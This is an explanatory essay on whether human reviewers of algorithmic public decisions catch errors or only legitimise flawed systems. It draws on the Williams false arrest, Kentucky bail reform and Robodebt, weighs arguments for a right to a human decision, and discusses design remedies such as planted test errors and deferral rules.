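Involving a human does not always remove people's distrust of AI, however. In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study cited by In-Mind, Moritz Reis, Florian Reis and Wilfried Kunde showed people identical medical advice and varied only its supposed source. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when they believed it came from a physician working with AI than when they believed it came from a physician alone.

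It is reasonable to trust a system more when someone competent checks it. The *legitimising effect* that Green describes occurs only if a reviewer makes a system more acceptable without making it better. The In-Mind article argues that this can happen when a doctor approves an AI's diagnoses without improving them, because patients may then trust the diagnoses more than they should. The article bases this claim on a theoretical model of how people judge trustworthiness, not on an experiment.

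In a survey experiment, Ari Waldman and Kirsten Martin asked people to rate the legitimacy of hypothetical public decisions (*Governing Algorithmic Decisions*, 2022). Including a human in the loop raised the ratings even when the decisions were likely to contain significant errors. This is good evidence that a reviewer can make a bad system more acceptable to people who read a short description of it. It doesn't show whether a claimant who lost her rent money because of a decision would respond the same way.

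Such ratings also don't show that regulators, journalists or courts investigate less when a reviewer is present, which is what a shield against scrutiny would require. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens. They compare the phrase "human in the loop" to environmental claims that make companies' products look greener than they are. They also point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, would have excluded systems in which a human played a role, giving companies a reason to say that one did. But their argument is conceptual, and they propose surveys and fieldwork to find out what people described as "in the loop" actually do.

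### Blaming the investigator

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who is blamed when a system fails, despite having had little control over it. Elish's comparison is that the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organisations behind it, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

Green's example is the arrest of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police wrongly accused of shoplifting after using facial recognition on a security camera image of the thief. According to CBS News, an old driving licence photo of Williams ranked ninth among 243 possible matches, and an analyst sent it to detectives as a lead, not as grounds for an arrest. The detective did little other investigation before getting a warrant.

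Before arresting Williams, police showed his picture to a witness in a photo line-up, though Green says they arrested him solely because of the match. The line-up added little to the match as evidence. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a line-up "rigged", because it includes a photo a computer already chosen for its resemblance to the culprit. A witness who picks that photo may only be noticing the same resemblance. In that case, the police counted one piece of evidence twice, much as the radiologists did when an AI had read the same X-ray.

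James Craig, the police chief, blamed "sloppy" investigative work and told CBS News that "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The department disciplined the detective and removed a commanding officer from his post. Green reports that representatives of all three companies behind the system also blamed the investigators. In 2023 the false arrest of a pregnant woman led to a third lawsuit of this kind against the city, according to BridgeDetroit. Michigan Public's *Detroit Police Chief says faulty police work, not facial recognition, to blame* (2023) reported that Craig's successor, James White, also blamed investigative lapses and not the technology.

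The chiefs had a point, since a detective who had treated the match as only a lead would probably not have arrested Williams. But the department knew how often its detectives would have to catch the software's errors. Techdirt's *Detroit Police Chief Says Facial Recognition Software Involved In Bogus Arrest* (2020) quotes Craig's estimate that the software would misidentify people about 96% of the time if police used it by itself. Green repeats the figure without that condition, which makes it sound as if the whole procedure failed that often.

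Even with the condition, the figure supports Green's argument. The department kept a tool that its own chief believed was almost always wrong when used alone, and justified this by saying that detectives would check the results. When a search returns 243 candidates for one thief, at least 242 are wrong. The detective was therefore doing most of the identification, and the department should have designed and supervised that work accordingly.

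The blame extended beyond the investigators. The city agreed to pay Williams $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*), although the *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024) contains no admission of liability. According to the ACLU's summary, the police also agreed never to request an arrest warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. Detectives must document independent evidence and get two supervisors to sign off. The summary adds that the department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to get a warrant, and that a federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

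Williams's case therefore supports Green's account of whom officials blame, but not the idea that blaming investigators ended scrutiny, because the lawsuit led to much stricter controls on the whole procedure. Still, the suit took more than four years, and police may continue to use the software, which Green thinks cities should ban.

Ordinary people may also tend to blame the human. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020), Edmond Awad and colleagues described to participants hypothetical fatal crashes in which a person and a machine shared control of the car. If only one of them had made an error, participants blamed that one more, whether it was the person or the machine. If both had made errors, participants blamed the machine less. This fits the crumple zone idea, although people may judge a caseworker who signs a letter differently from a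 driver who fails to brake.

### A recommendation as cover

A recommendation can also protect the person who follows it. Albright studied a Kentucky law of June 2011 that recommended bail without payment for all defendants with low or moderate risk scores and made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. Judges could hear the same risk levels before the law, so the recommendation gave most of them no new information about the defendant.

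*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that about 90% of cases had low or moderate risk scores, but judges granted lenient bail in only 32% of these before the law took effect. Afterward, lenient bail for low- and moderate-risk defendants rose by about 15 percentage points, or roughly half. It did not rise similarly for high-risk defendants.

The law also required judges to consider the risk levels, so some of this increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. Albright estimates that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. Allowing for the cases in which they had not, the recommendation alone raised lenient bail by 4.6 to 6.2 percentage points for defendants just below the high-risk cut-off. Only about 16% of defendants just above the cut-off received lenient bail, so this was an increase of 30–40%. Lenient bail also rose by about 15 percentage points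 among people accused of misdemeanours who had no risk factors, although judges had little need of a score to see that they were low-risk.

Albright's explanation is that the law shielded judges from some of the blame for mistakes. If a judge releases someone who is then rearrested, the judge can say that she followed the recommendation. "Some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature," Albright told McKay. But the study measures bail decisions, not blame, and other explanations are possible. Judges had to give a reason for departing from the recommendation, though "flight risk" was enough, and they also learned from the law what the legislature wanted. Either could have made them more lenient.

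White defendants benefited more from the new leniency. Before the law took effect, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received lenient bail at similar rates. Afterwards, white defendants received it about 10 percentage points more often. Most of this gap arose because judges who saw mainly white defendants responded more strongly to the recommendation, not because individual judges treated the two groups differently. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson had found a similar pattern in a 2018 study of the same reform. The statewide recommendation created a disparity because judges could decide how far to follow it.

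If Albright is right, judges in Kentucky could blame the legislature, whereas Detroit's police chief blamed the detective. This is probably because the two authorities described the algorithm's output differently. Kentucky's legislature shared responsibility for the result because it told judges what to do with a low score. Detroit's police told detectives that a match was only a lead, so a detective who treated it as more was responsible for doing so. Agencies that want to avoid blame therefore have a reason to call every output advisory, as Detroit did, no matter how often their staff act on it.

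The reviewer's own incentives favour following the recommendation, because a caseworker who follows it may be protected from blame if it is wrong, while one who mistakenly overrides it has no such protection. Albright cites a school therapist who described how hard it is to release someone whom a tool has labelled high-risk.

### A flawed system without reviewers

If human reviewers shield bad systems, a bad system without them should be easier to expose. Australia's Robodebt scheme is a useful test because the government had largely removed human review. From 2015 to 2019, the government pursued about 430,000 benefit recipients for some 1.7 billion Australian dollars in debts it had no legal right to claim.

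Robodebt compared the income people reported to the benefits agency each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. Staff had previously investigated mismatches themselves, for instance by asking employers for pay records. Under the scheme, recipients had to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the system spread their annual income evenly over the year and calculated a debt from the average. A man who earned 26,000 dollars in the first half of a year and claimed benefits in the second would appear to have earned 1,000 dollars every fortnight, including those when he earned nothing.

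A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". Its report shows that nobody checked many of the debts before the notices went out, but several people had examined the method. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging income in this way would not comply with the law, and officials left this advice out of the proposal to cabinet. In 2017 Colleen Taylor, who worked on these debts, warned senior officials about the errors she was seeing. The same year Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times that averaged income did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal or change the method, and the rulings remained unpublished.

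Robodebt is strong evidence against simply abolishing the requirement. The scheme lasted four years even though no reviewer made it look safe, and it produced far more errors than the earlier staff could have made. Green doesn't propose full automation either, and wants agencies to justify their systems publicly before using them. But Robodebt also shows that people who find an error may be unable to do anything about it. Taylor and Carney both identified the flaw, but the officials running the scheme did not have to act on what they said.

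Reviewers can expose a bad system if someone with power over it listens. In the Williams case, Craig praised a third investigator who noticed that the video was unclear, doubted the evidence as a whole and alerted prosecutors, according to One News Page's *Detroit says 'shoddy' work led to arrest tied to technology*. The investigator stepped in only after the arrest, but a fully automated process would have had no such investigator.

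### What would show entrenchment?

Whether a weak safeguard is better than none depends on what the agency would do without it. Suppose a benefits tool would wrongly stop 100 payments a year on its own and 80 with human reviewers, while caseworkers without the tool would wrongly stop 40. Suppose also that the office has a 50% chance of adopting the tool if no reviewer is required, but a 90% chance if the law requires one, because having a reviewer overcomes objections.

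Without the requirement, the expected number of wrongly stopped payments is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 40 = 70. With it, the expected number is 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × 40 = 76. Although the reviewers catch some errors, the requirement raises the expected number because it makes the office more likely to adopt a tool that is worse than its caseworkers.

If caseworkers without the tool would wrongly stop 90 payments, the requirement reduces the expected number from 95 to 81. The same reassurance then does good because it helps a better arrangement replace a worse one. Green's argument is strongest for tools that perform worse than the staff they assist, and public reassurance may be a benefit when the tool is good.

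To show entrenchment, researchers would need to compare similar agencies with and without the requirement, or the same agencies before and after a legislature introduced it. They would have to record which tools the agencies adopted, how accurate the tools were, whether anyone tested them, how long each stayed in use after someone found a serious flaw, and who faced consequences. Studying famous failures can't replace this comparison, because if the requirement completely shielded a flawed system from scrutiny, there would be no scandal to study.

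Neither Green nor Wilson and colleagues report such a comparison, and nobody appears to have made one. Albright's study comes closest in method, but it tests the effect of adding a recommendation, and Kentucky's judges made the final decision both before and after it was added. Britain has relaxed its restriction on solely automated decisions while the EU has kept Article 22, so researchers could follow similar tools in both places to see whether those without reviewers are tested more or less.

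## Are there reasons for a human decision besides accuracy?

A legislature might want a person to decide even if reviewers corrected no more errors than they caused. Someone who loses a benefit may want an official to consider her circumstances, understand how the loss will affect her, explain the decision and listen to her objections. Lawyers and philosophers have based several arguments on such wishes, but the arguments don't all require the same kind of person.

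Suppose a woman applies to the benefits office for housing support. The law excludes anyone who gave up an affordable home without good reason. The office's algorithm finds that she ended a tenancy although her income covered the rent, so it recommends refusing her application. She left because a neighbour had threatened her son. She never went to the police, and no database contains the reason.

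A caseworker could decide a person's claim before any refusal is sent, a tribunal could hear the appeal afterwards, and the head of the agency could answer for the algorithm by explaining why the agency uses it and changing it if it fails. People who call for "a human in the loop" often confuse these roles, but requiring a human final decision provides only the caseworker.

### Facts that no rule foresaw

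*Individual justice* is the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier cases. Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgement can do this. An algorithm trained on past claims treats the woman like everyone else with the same recorded features. More data would make that group smaller, but the algorithm would still judge her as a member of it.

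Collecting more data may not be enough for an office to catch exceptions. Binns argued in *Imagining Data, Between Laplace's Demon and the Rule of Succession* (2018) that the necessary data may never exist. A lender may have no record of how people with low credit scores repay, because nobody lent to them. The benefits office could add a box for threats from neighbours, but only after someone had thought to ask about them.

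This is a good reason to let the woman speak, but a weaker one for having a person decide. A caseworker who sees only the algorithm's file learns nothing about the neighbour, whereas a current language model could read a letter about the threats even if nobody had planned for one. Binns could answer that the model would still be generalising from its training data. But caseworkers also learn what counts as a good reason partly from earlier claims, so probably nobody judges a case without generalising.

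Some scholars object to statistical evidence even when it is accurate. In *The Death of the Legal Subject* (2022), Geddes argues that judging people by population patterns conflicts with the law's commitment to evaluating the individual. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), the law professor Aziz Huq tests this kind of objection with the example of a laptop whose screensaver is blue 90% of the time. A friend who walks past and sees blue has evidence that depends on what the screen showed, whereas the owner, who is out, assumes it was blue only because it usually is.

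Huq accepts that this difference may matter when officials hold people responsible for something they did. A penalty based only on statistics would apply to them whatever they had done, so it would not deter anyone. He thinks the difference doesn't matter for predictions, such as whether a defendant will miss a court date. The woman's refusal depends on why she left her home in March, so Huq's distinction gives her a claim to have someone look at her reasons. But he adds that an office could also give individual evidence to a machine.

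Judging each case on its own merits can also make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines, in effect a simple algorithm, advisory instead of binding. Huq reports that differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, almost doubling in some jurisdictions, and that some studies found wider racial gaps. Huq doubts that this happened because judges were responding to circumstances that the guidelines ignored.

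Unforeseen facts help a claimant only if the law lets an official consider them. If the law excluded everyone who had given up an affordable home in the past six months, a caseworker would have to refuse the woman. Huq therefore expects human review to add little where the law lists the relevant facts in advance, as benefit rules often do. In this case, the words "good reason" let the caseworker use some judgement.

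### Being judged by a person

The argument from dignity is that someone who may lose her home should face a person who can understand what that means. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) cites dignity in calling for people to keep the final say, or a power of review, over decisions that affect liberty or life opportunities. Solove and Matsumi argue in the Fordham Law Review (2024) that decisions about people involve emotional and moral considerations that algorithms are not ready to weigh and may never be.

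*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) gives the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, discovers an undiagnosed learning disability, and can then extend deadlines or arrange tutoring. Her empathy helps because she has time to talk and something to offer. A caseworker who has forty claims to clear by noon and can only pay or refuse each one doesn't have that time or those options.

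Huq replies that a human decision can be less dignified than an automated one. A claimant may have to describe her failings to a powerful stranger who is in a hurry or takes a dislike to her. He mentions a therapy chatbot whose users found it easier to talk to because they didn't feel judged, and suggests that welfare claimants, who often face stigma, might feel the same. The woman might rather type an account of the threats than give it in person. Preferences may also change. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public may in time call for governments to use AI to make decisions.

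Dignity need not depend on how people feel, though. In 2006 Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the state shoot down a hijacked plane in some circumstances, because it treated people as objects. A refusal that nobody thought about might wrong the woman in a similar but far milder way, even if she preferred it. If so, a refusal that a caseworker signed without thinking would wrong her too. The argument supports giving each case a person's attention, which a rule about who makes the final decision can't guarantee. Since claimants differ in what they find degrading, a right to ask for a person may suit them better than a rule that imposes one on everybody.

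### Reasons and answerability

*The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law* (Tasioulas, 2024) opens with a passage from Plato's *Laws* that compares two kinds of doctor. Those who treat slaves prescribe without explaining or listening. The doctor who treats free people learns from his patients, explains the illness and prescribes nothing without their consent. The speakers agree that the doctor who explains is better. Part of his advantage is accuracy, because he learns from his patients, but he also treats them as people who deserve an explanation.

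Tasioulas then discusses legal scholars who care mainly about results. Eugene Volokh, for instance, would in principle let AI replace judges if a panel of expert lawyers found its opinions at least as persuasive as human ones. By that test, the woman has no complaint if her refusal letter gives reasons a lawyer would accept.

But the reasons in a letter may have played no part in the decision. She could disprove them all and still get the same result. This justifies demanding the real reasons, but not preferring a human decision-maker. In *Loomis*, nobody could check the trial judge's assurance that the COMPAS score had made no difference to the sentence. A right to reasons also doesn't depend on a human making the decision. According to *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice has held that people must receive enough information to verify an automated decision's accuracy and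 see how the method led to the result.

Huq points out that governments often act without giving reasons, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case, and that the reasons behind an algorithm lie in its designers' choices. The caseworker can say why she thought a neighbour's threats were not a good reason to move, but the woman would have to ask whoever approved the algorithm why the office counts the end of a tenancy against people and how it chose its threshold.

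One argument for requiring a human decision is that the person who makes it should answer for any harm it does. Corrêa and colleagues note that an AI system has no legal personality, and that only people can compensate a victim or respond to the threat of a penalty. However, even when an algorithm decides, the agency using it can pay compensation and the agency's head can lose her job. Making the caseworker answer for the algorithm would put the blame on someone with little control over it.

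### Someone to persuade

An automated background check wrongly flagged Catherine Taylor of Arkansas, and she was denied federal housing assistance. The mistake was discovered only because one person took the trouble to look into the result. Huq takes the story from Cathy O'Neil's book *Weapons of Math Destruction* and treats it as perhaps the most powerful illustration of why people want a human decision.

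Someone in Taylor's position needs a chance to persuade whoever can change the result. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, objects that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional using the system and neglects whether the person affected can understand and question the decision. Requiring a human final decision has the same weakness, because a caseworker can decide a claim without hearing from the claimant, whereas an appeal gives her a hearing.

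Claimants won 58% of British benefit appeals between July and September 2025, according to Benefits and Work's *More PIP appeals fail as waiting list quadruples in 4 years*. The rate was 63% for Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a disability benefit, and 48% for Universal Credit, the main means-tested benefit. Officials, not algorithms, decide PIP claims, so having a person make the first decision doesn't remove the need for someone to hear appeals.

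A claimant may win an appeal even if the first official was careful. According to a government answer reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament, claimants may bring new evidence, including what they say at the hearing. In Northern Ireland, claimants won 65.1% of the PIP appeals they attended in person and 56.6% of those they attended remotely, according to Law Centre NI's *Social security appeal statistics 2025-26*. Claimants who chose a decision on the papers alone did worse than those who asked for a hearing. People with stronger cases may be more likely to attend, so the format may not explain the whole difference. Still, a hearing would give the woman an obvious chance to mention the neighbour.

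Most decisions never reach a tribunal. In response to the BBC Shared Data Unit's *Half of disability benefits appeals won in tribunal court* (2019), the government said that only about 5% of all disability claims were overturned. Claimants must usually ask the department to reconsider before they can appeal, and the Institute for Fiscal Studies' *What is driving increases in tribunal backlogs?* (2026) finds that this step reduces the number of cases reaching tribunals. It may do so by correcting mistakes or by wearing people out. Nobody can tell from the success rate of appeals how many of those who gave up would have won, which is a version of the selective labels problem.

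Those who persist also have to wait. Benefits and Work's *Almost 100,000 wait for appeal as success rates fall* reports a backlog of 99,000 cases at the end of 2025. The tribunal completed 26,000 cases between July and September. At that rate, clearing the backlog would take nearly a year, and the woman could be without a home for much of it.

Huq objects that appeals may add errors if the wrong people use them. He expects wealth, knowledge or social class to predict who appeals. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, he imagines wealthy parents who get their children's deserved low grades raised. Suppose an office refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly. A fifth of the rightly refused and a fifth of the wrongly refused appeal, and a tribunal decides 80% of the appeals correctly. It will correct 16 wrongful refusals but grant 36 claims it should have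 rejected, so appeals add 20 errors. They still reduce harm if a wrongful refusal is four times as harmful as a wrongful grant.

In that example only 26% of appeals succeed, compared with 58% in Britain. If British tribunals are equally accurate, about 63 of every 100 people who appeal were wrongly refused, and tribunals correct about 51 of those refusals while making about 7 wrongful grants. So the British figures suggest that appeals reduce errors, unless tribunals lean towards claimants. Huq's expectation about who appeals is a plausible guess. Among people who claim means-tested benefits, those who give up may simply have less energy or worse advice, which would be a reason to make appeals easier.

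### Powers that belong to an office

The US Constitution gives criminal defendants a right to a jury. Huq thinks this right, as courts now interpret it, likely bars a machine from deciding the facts of guilt or innocence. That would be true however accurate the machine was, because the jury's authority comes from the Constitution, not from its record of accuracy. Similarly, an official given a power by statute must often exercise it herself unless the law lets her delegate it.

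*Metis AI* (Li, 2026) makes the broader claim that some tasks require a particular person to bear responsibility even if AI could easily do the work, and that a diagnosis signed by a physician is a different social act from an identical one produced by an algorithm. This describes how institutions work now, but legislatures can change who holds a power. The argument from authority therefore shows only what officials may do under existing law. A legislature would need a further reason to keep a person in the role, such as the jury's value as a check on the state.

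The argument is also weaker for benefits than for criminal trials, because a benefits agency typically spreads its power among a large staff already. But if the law entrusts the woman's claim to a particular officer, that officer gives the power away by routinely following the score, even if she signs every letter.

### A right to a better machine

Huq concludes that none of these arguments justifies a general right to a human decision. He proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision instead. At a minimum, the tool must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's usual performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality. Improving a tool helps everyone subject to its decisions, while individual reviews use scarce resources and may introduce new errors. Replacing a tool with human judgment can also make decisions less accurate. In 2018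 Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and dropped a highly effective tool for finding defective water pipes, and the human choices that replaced it had a far lower success rate.

A well-calibrated algorithm might still refuse the woman by mistake. Huq argues that a single mistake is not in itself a legal or moral wrong, since criminal courts accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof beyond reasonable doubt instead of certainty. But criminal courts also let convicted people appeal.

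Huq also concedes to defenders of human decisions that machines should be kept out of decisions that involve ethical judgement, at least for the foreseeable future. Deciding whether a threat to a child is a good reason to leave home involves ethical judgement, so by his standard the office could let an algorithm check the woman's income but not decide whether she was right to move.

A claimant cannot tell from one refusal whether the tool is well calibrated. A run of successful appeals can reveal a flaw, as Huq acknowledges, but it helps other claimants only if someone in charge has to respond. Terry Carney's tribunal rulings against Robodebt identified the central flaw in its method, but the scheme continued.

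### Who should do what in the woman's case?

| Argument | Caseworker who decides the claim | Tribunal that hears the appeal | Head of agency who answers for the algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual justice | Yes, if she asks why the woman left | Yes | No |
| Dignity | Yes, if she gives the case real attention | Yes, but late | No |
| Reasons and answerability | Only for her own judgement | Only for its ruling | Yes |
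| Contestability | Only if the woman can reach her before the refusal | Yes | Only by fixing flaws that appeals reveal |
| Authority | If the law gives her the power | For appeals, if the law gives it the power | If the law gives the agency the power |

None of these arguments justifies requiring a caseworker who only confirms the recommendation. She never learns about the neighbour, gives the woman no attention and has no reasons of her own to explain. The woman can't persuade her, because they never talk. If the law entrusted the decision to her, the algorithm is making it instead. Anyone who defends the requirement on these grounds has to defend a stricter version, in which caseworkers talk to claimants.

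That version may take less staff time than it seems, because every argument except the one about authority applies mainly to refusals. If an algorithm recommends refusing 100 of 1,000 claims, a caseworker who spends six minutes on every claim needs 100 hours. In the same time, the caseworker could spend an hour with each of the 100 people facing a refusal.

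## What makes human review work better, and what could replace it?

A caseworker who spent an hour with each claimant would learn facts that the algorithm lacks, but this is expensive. Most research on improving review has instead tried cheaper changes to what the reviewer sees on the screen and when she sees it.

### Who should judge first?

A caseworker who sees a score before she reads the claim may read the claim differently. An obvious remedy is to have her record her own judgement first. Green cites experiments in which this helped people use an algorithm's advice. It may also make them slower to accept good advice, as with the clinicians who stuck with their first diagnoses.

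In a trial, Everett and colleagues compared physicians who saw the AI's analysis first with physicians who gave their own answer first. The AI-first group scored three points higher overall, but that gap could easily be chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), since the trial was large enough to detect only differences of about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would affect a patient's care, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (1.1 to 16). The researchers call the trial exploratory, so this result needs repeating.

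Among physicians who answered before seeing the AI's analysis, seeing it raised the score for diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. Holding more firmly to their first answers would therefore probably have hurt their scores more than it helped. With a less accurate AI, it could help more than it hurts.

The trial also showed that a physician's answers can influence the AI's. Physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case, and the system sometimes used them even though the researchers had instructed it to ignore them. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's list 48% of the time when the AI had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. When the AI's list matched a physician's, it may therefore have been partly repeating her own diagnoses. An office can avoid this by running the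 system before the reviewer answers and hiding the output until she has finished.

A caseworker's first judgement, made before she sees the algorithm's recommendation, also shows what she would have decided alone. Without a record of it, an office can't tell whether she agrees with the algorithm or defers to it. But the algorithm saves her no time if she must first judge every claim herself. An office could ask for first judgements on a random tenth of claims, although she might take more care over those than over the rest.

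### Warnings about doubtful recommendations

Reviewers would waste less effort if they knew which recommendations to distrust. In the 2026 trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with training in AI worked through six written cases with access to recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. A control group saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. Each rating averaged the output of three language models from different families.

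Physicians who saw the warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the similar trial by Qazi and colleagues, planted errors lowered physicians' scores by about 14 points. Warnings may therefore recover around half of such a loss, though the two trials used different models and different physicians.

The trial can't show whether the benchmark figure or the traffic light made the difference. Other models may also spot planted errors more easily than real ones. The three models that produced the ratings didn't make the planted errors, but models trained on similar data may make the same real errors and so fail to spot them.

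Errors were also far more common in the trial than they would be in most offices. Suppose a light turns red for 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones. If half of all recommendations are wrong, as in the trial, about 94% of red lights mark a real error. If an algorithm is wrong about 20 of 1,000 claims, the light turns red for 16 of those and for 49 of the 980 correct recommendations, so about a quarter of red lights mark a real error.

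Such a light would still help a caseworker a lot, because she could study 65 claims closely instead of skimming 1,000. But she would do harm if she reversed the decision on every claim marked red, and she would be less likely to find the four errors marked green.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence mostly doesn't show that explaining an algorithm's result helps reviewers catch errors, though legislators often want reviewers to have such explanations. Green cites experiments in which explanations didn't improve people's use of predictions and made them trust wrong ones more. In one, this happened even though the explanations had no basis in how the algorithm worked.

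The European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, published a review called *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). The review describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. The review also cites work by Vasconcelos and colleagues suggesting that explanations can reduce automation bias when the task is hard, the explanation is simple and people have an incentive to get the answer right.

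These findings may differ because only some explanations make a recommendation easier to check. If the screen shows that the rent on a claim is ten times the local average, a caseworker can spot a missing decimal point in seconds. A list of thirty weighted factors gives her nothing she can verify. Explanations may still be worth providing because claimants need them to appeal, but an office should not count them as a safeguard until it has tested them on its own staff.

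### Planting errors to see who catches them

An office can measure how well its reviewers catch errors by planting known errors in their work. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which inserts realistic but fictional threats into the X-ray images that security staff screen. The threats appear at unpredictable moments, and the software immediately tells the screener whether she caught or missed each one. This keeps her alert when real threats are rare and gives her the feedback that most reviewers lack. The EDPS gives no figures for how much it improves detection.

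A benefits office could measure how often caseworkers catch errors by slipping fictitious claims with wrong recommendations into their regular work. If a caseworker corrects 30 out of 50, her estimated catch rate is 60%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. At one fictitious claim per working day, testing her on 50 claims would take ten weeks.

The catch rate is not enough by itself, because someone who overrode everything would catch every planted error. Suppose the algorithm is wrong about a share *e* of real claims and the caseworker catches a share *c* of those errors. Her correct overrides make up a share *ce* of all claims. If she overrides a share *r* in total, the remaining *r* − *ce* reverse correct recommendations. When each decision is a simple yes or no, her overrides therefore improve accuracy only if

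*r* < 2*ce*.

If an algorithm is wrong on 2% of claims and a caseworker catches 60% of its errors, she lowers the office's accuracy when she overrides more than 24 claims in 1,000. The office can count her overrides and estimate her catch rate from planted claims, but it needs a separate test of the algorithm to find its error rate, *e*.

The calculation also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, but reviewers may learn to recognise fakes. Caseworkers also can't phone a fictitious claimant, so the method measures only what they notice in the file.

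For critical decisions, the EDPS also suggests adding a second reviewer, who may work without knowing the first one's answer. If two caseworkers each caught 60% of errors independently, they would catch 84% between them. In practice they would tend to miss the same errors, because they would see the same file and recommendation. The office would also pay for two reviews, and if either caseworker could override, they would reverse more correct recommendations.

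### Sending reviewers only the cases they do better

Even with a well-designed screen, a caseworker may spend most of her day on claims that the algorithm judges better than she does. A *deferral rule* sends her only the cases in which a person is likely to be more accurate and lets the system settle the rest. The office sorts past claims into types, estimates how often the algorithm and the caseworkers were right about each type, and assigns new claims accordingly. Suppose it has these figures for 1,000 claims:

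| Type of claim | Number | Algorithm right | Caseworker right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular wages | 800 | 98% | 92% |
| Irregular income | 150 | 70% | 90% |
| Dispute over who lives in the home | 50 | 66% | 60% |

The algorithm alone would decide 922 claims correctly, and caseworkers alone would decide 901 correctly. If caseworkers decided only the 150 claims with irregular income and the algorithm decided the rest, 952 decisions would be correct, 30 more than with the algorithm alone.

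Many systems use a simpler rule and send a case to a person whenever the algorithm's confidence is low. Here, that rule would also send caseworkers the 50 disputes over who lives in the home, and the total would fall to 949. A case that is hard for the algorithm may be even harder for a person, so the rule has to compare how well each is likely to do.

Everett and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Wilder and colleagues that applied this idea to pathologists looking for breast cancer that had spread. Wilder's team trained a model to be strongest where the pathologists were weakest, and to defer to them when appropriate.

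The method depends on knowing how accurate caseworkers are on each type of claim. To measure that, the office needs past claims that caseworkers judged without the algorithm and whose correct answers it later learned. Such records are scarce because of the selective labels problem.

A deferral rule also doesn't catch errors that the system makes with high confidence. The EDPS warns against assuming that systems will hand over unusual cases, because many have no mechanism to do it. An algorithm that treats an empty address field as a sign of fraud may wrongly flag, with high confidence, a claimant whose address is protected. The office therefore needs to send caseworkers a random sample of high-confidence cases too. In the EU, the office would also need to qualify for one of the exceptions in Article 22, because each benefit claim that the system settled would be a solely automated decision.

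### Limiting who may override

Because bail judges differed so much in skill, an office might let only reviewers with a proven record override the algorithm. Proving a record takes a lot of data. If 60 of a caseworker's 100 overrides turned out to be right, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, barely small enough to show that she is right more than half the time. Few caseworkers will have 100 overrides that the office can check, so the office would probably have to rely on planted errors as well.

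Caseworkers without a track record could refer doubtful claims to a colleague who has one. This would add some delay, but the office would still benefit from what those caseworkers notice. Where a law entitles people to a reviewer with authority to override, as Colorado's does, the office would have to send their requests to the authorised group.

Some agencies restrict every override instead. Green reports that Allegheny County requires a written justification and a supervisor's approval, and wants researchers to test whether this helps. The requirement adds extra work only when caseworkers disagree with the algorithm, so it may discourage good overrides as much as bad ones. An office could reduce that imbalance by also asking for reasons in a random sample of cases where the caseworker agreed.

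### Making the agency justify the system

Better human review can't fix a tool that an agency should never have adopted. Green therefore proposes *institutional oversight*, which controls the system as a whole and requires the agency to show that using an algorithm is justified before it does so.

In the first of Green's two stages, the agency writes a report showing that an algorithm belongs in the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, including facial recognition by police. For other uses, whether an algorithm belongs depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. A trustworthy algorithm has passed rigorous tests of accuracy and fairness for the task, and outsiders can inspect its code and training data.

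| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only people | Only people |
| Trustworthy algorithm | Mainly or only the algorithm | Mainly or only people |

Green would allow an algorithm to assist in the two cells marked "mainly or only people" if rigorous research showed a benefit. Under the grid, as under Huq's standard, a benefits office could automate the income check if its algorithm was good enough, but not the judgement of whether a claimant had good reason to leave her home. Green also warns that too much human involvement can make decisions worse when the algorithm is trustworthy and little discretion is needed.

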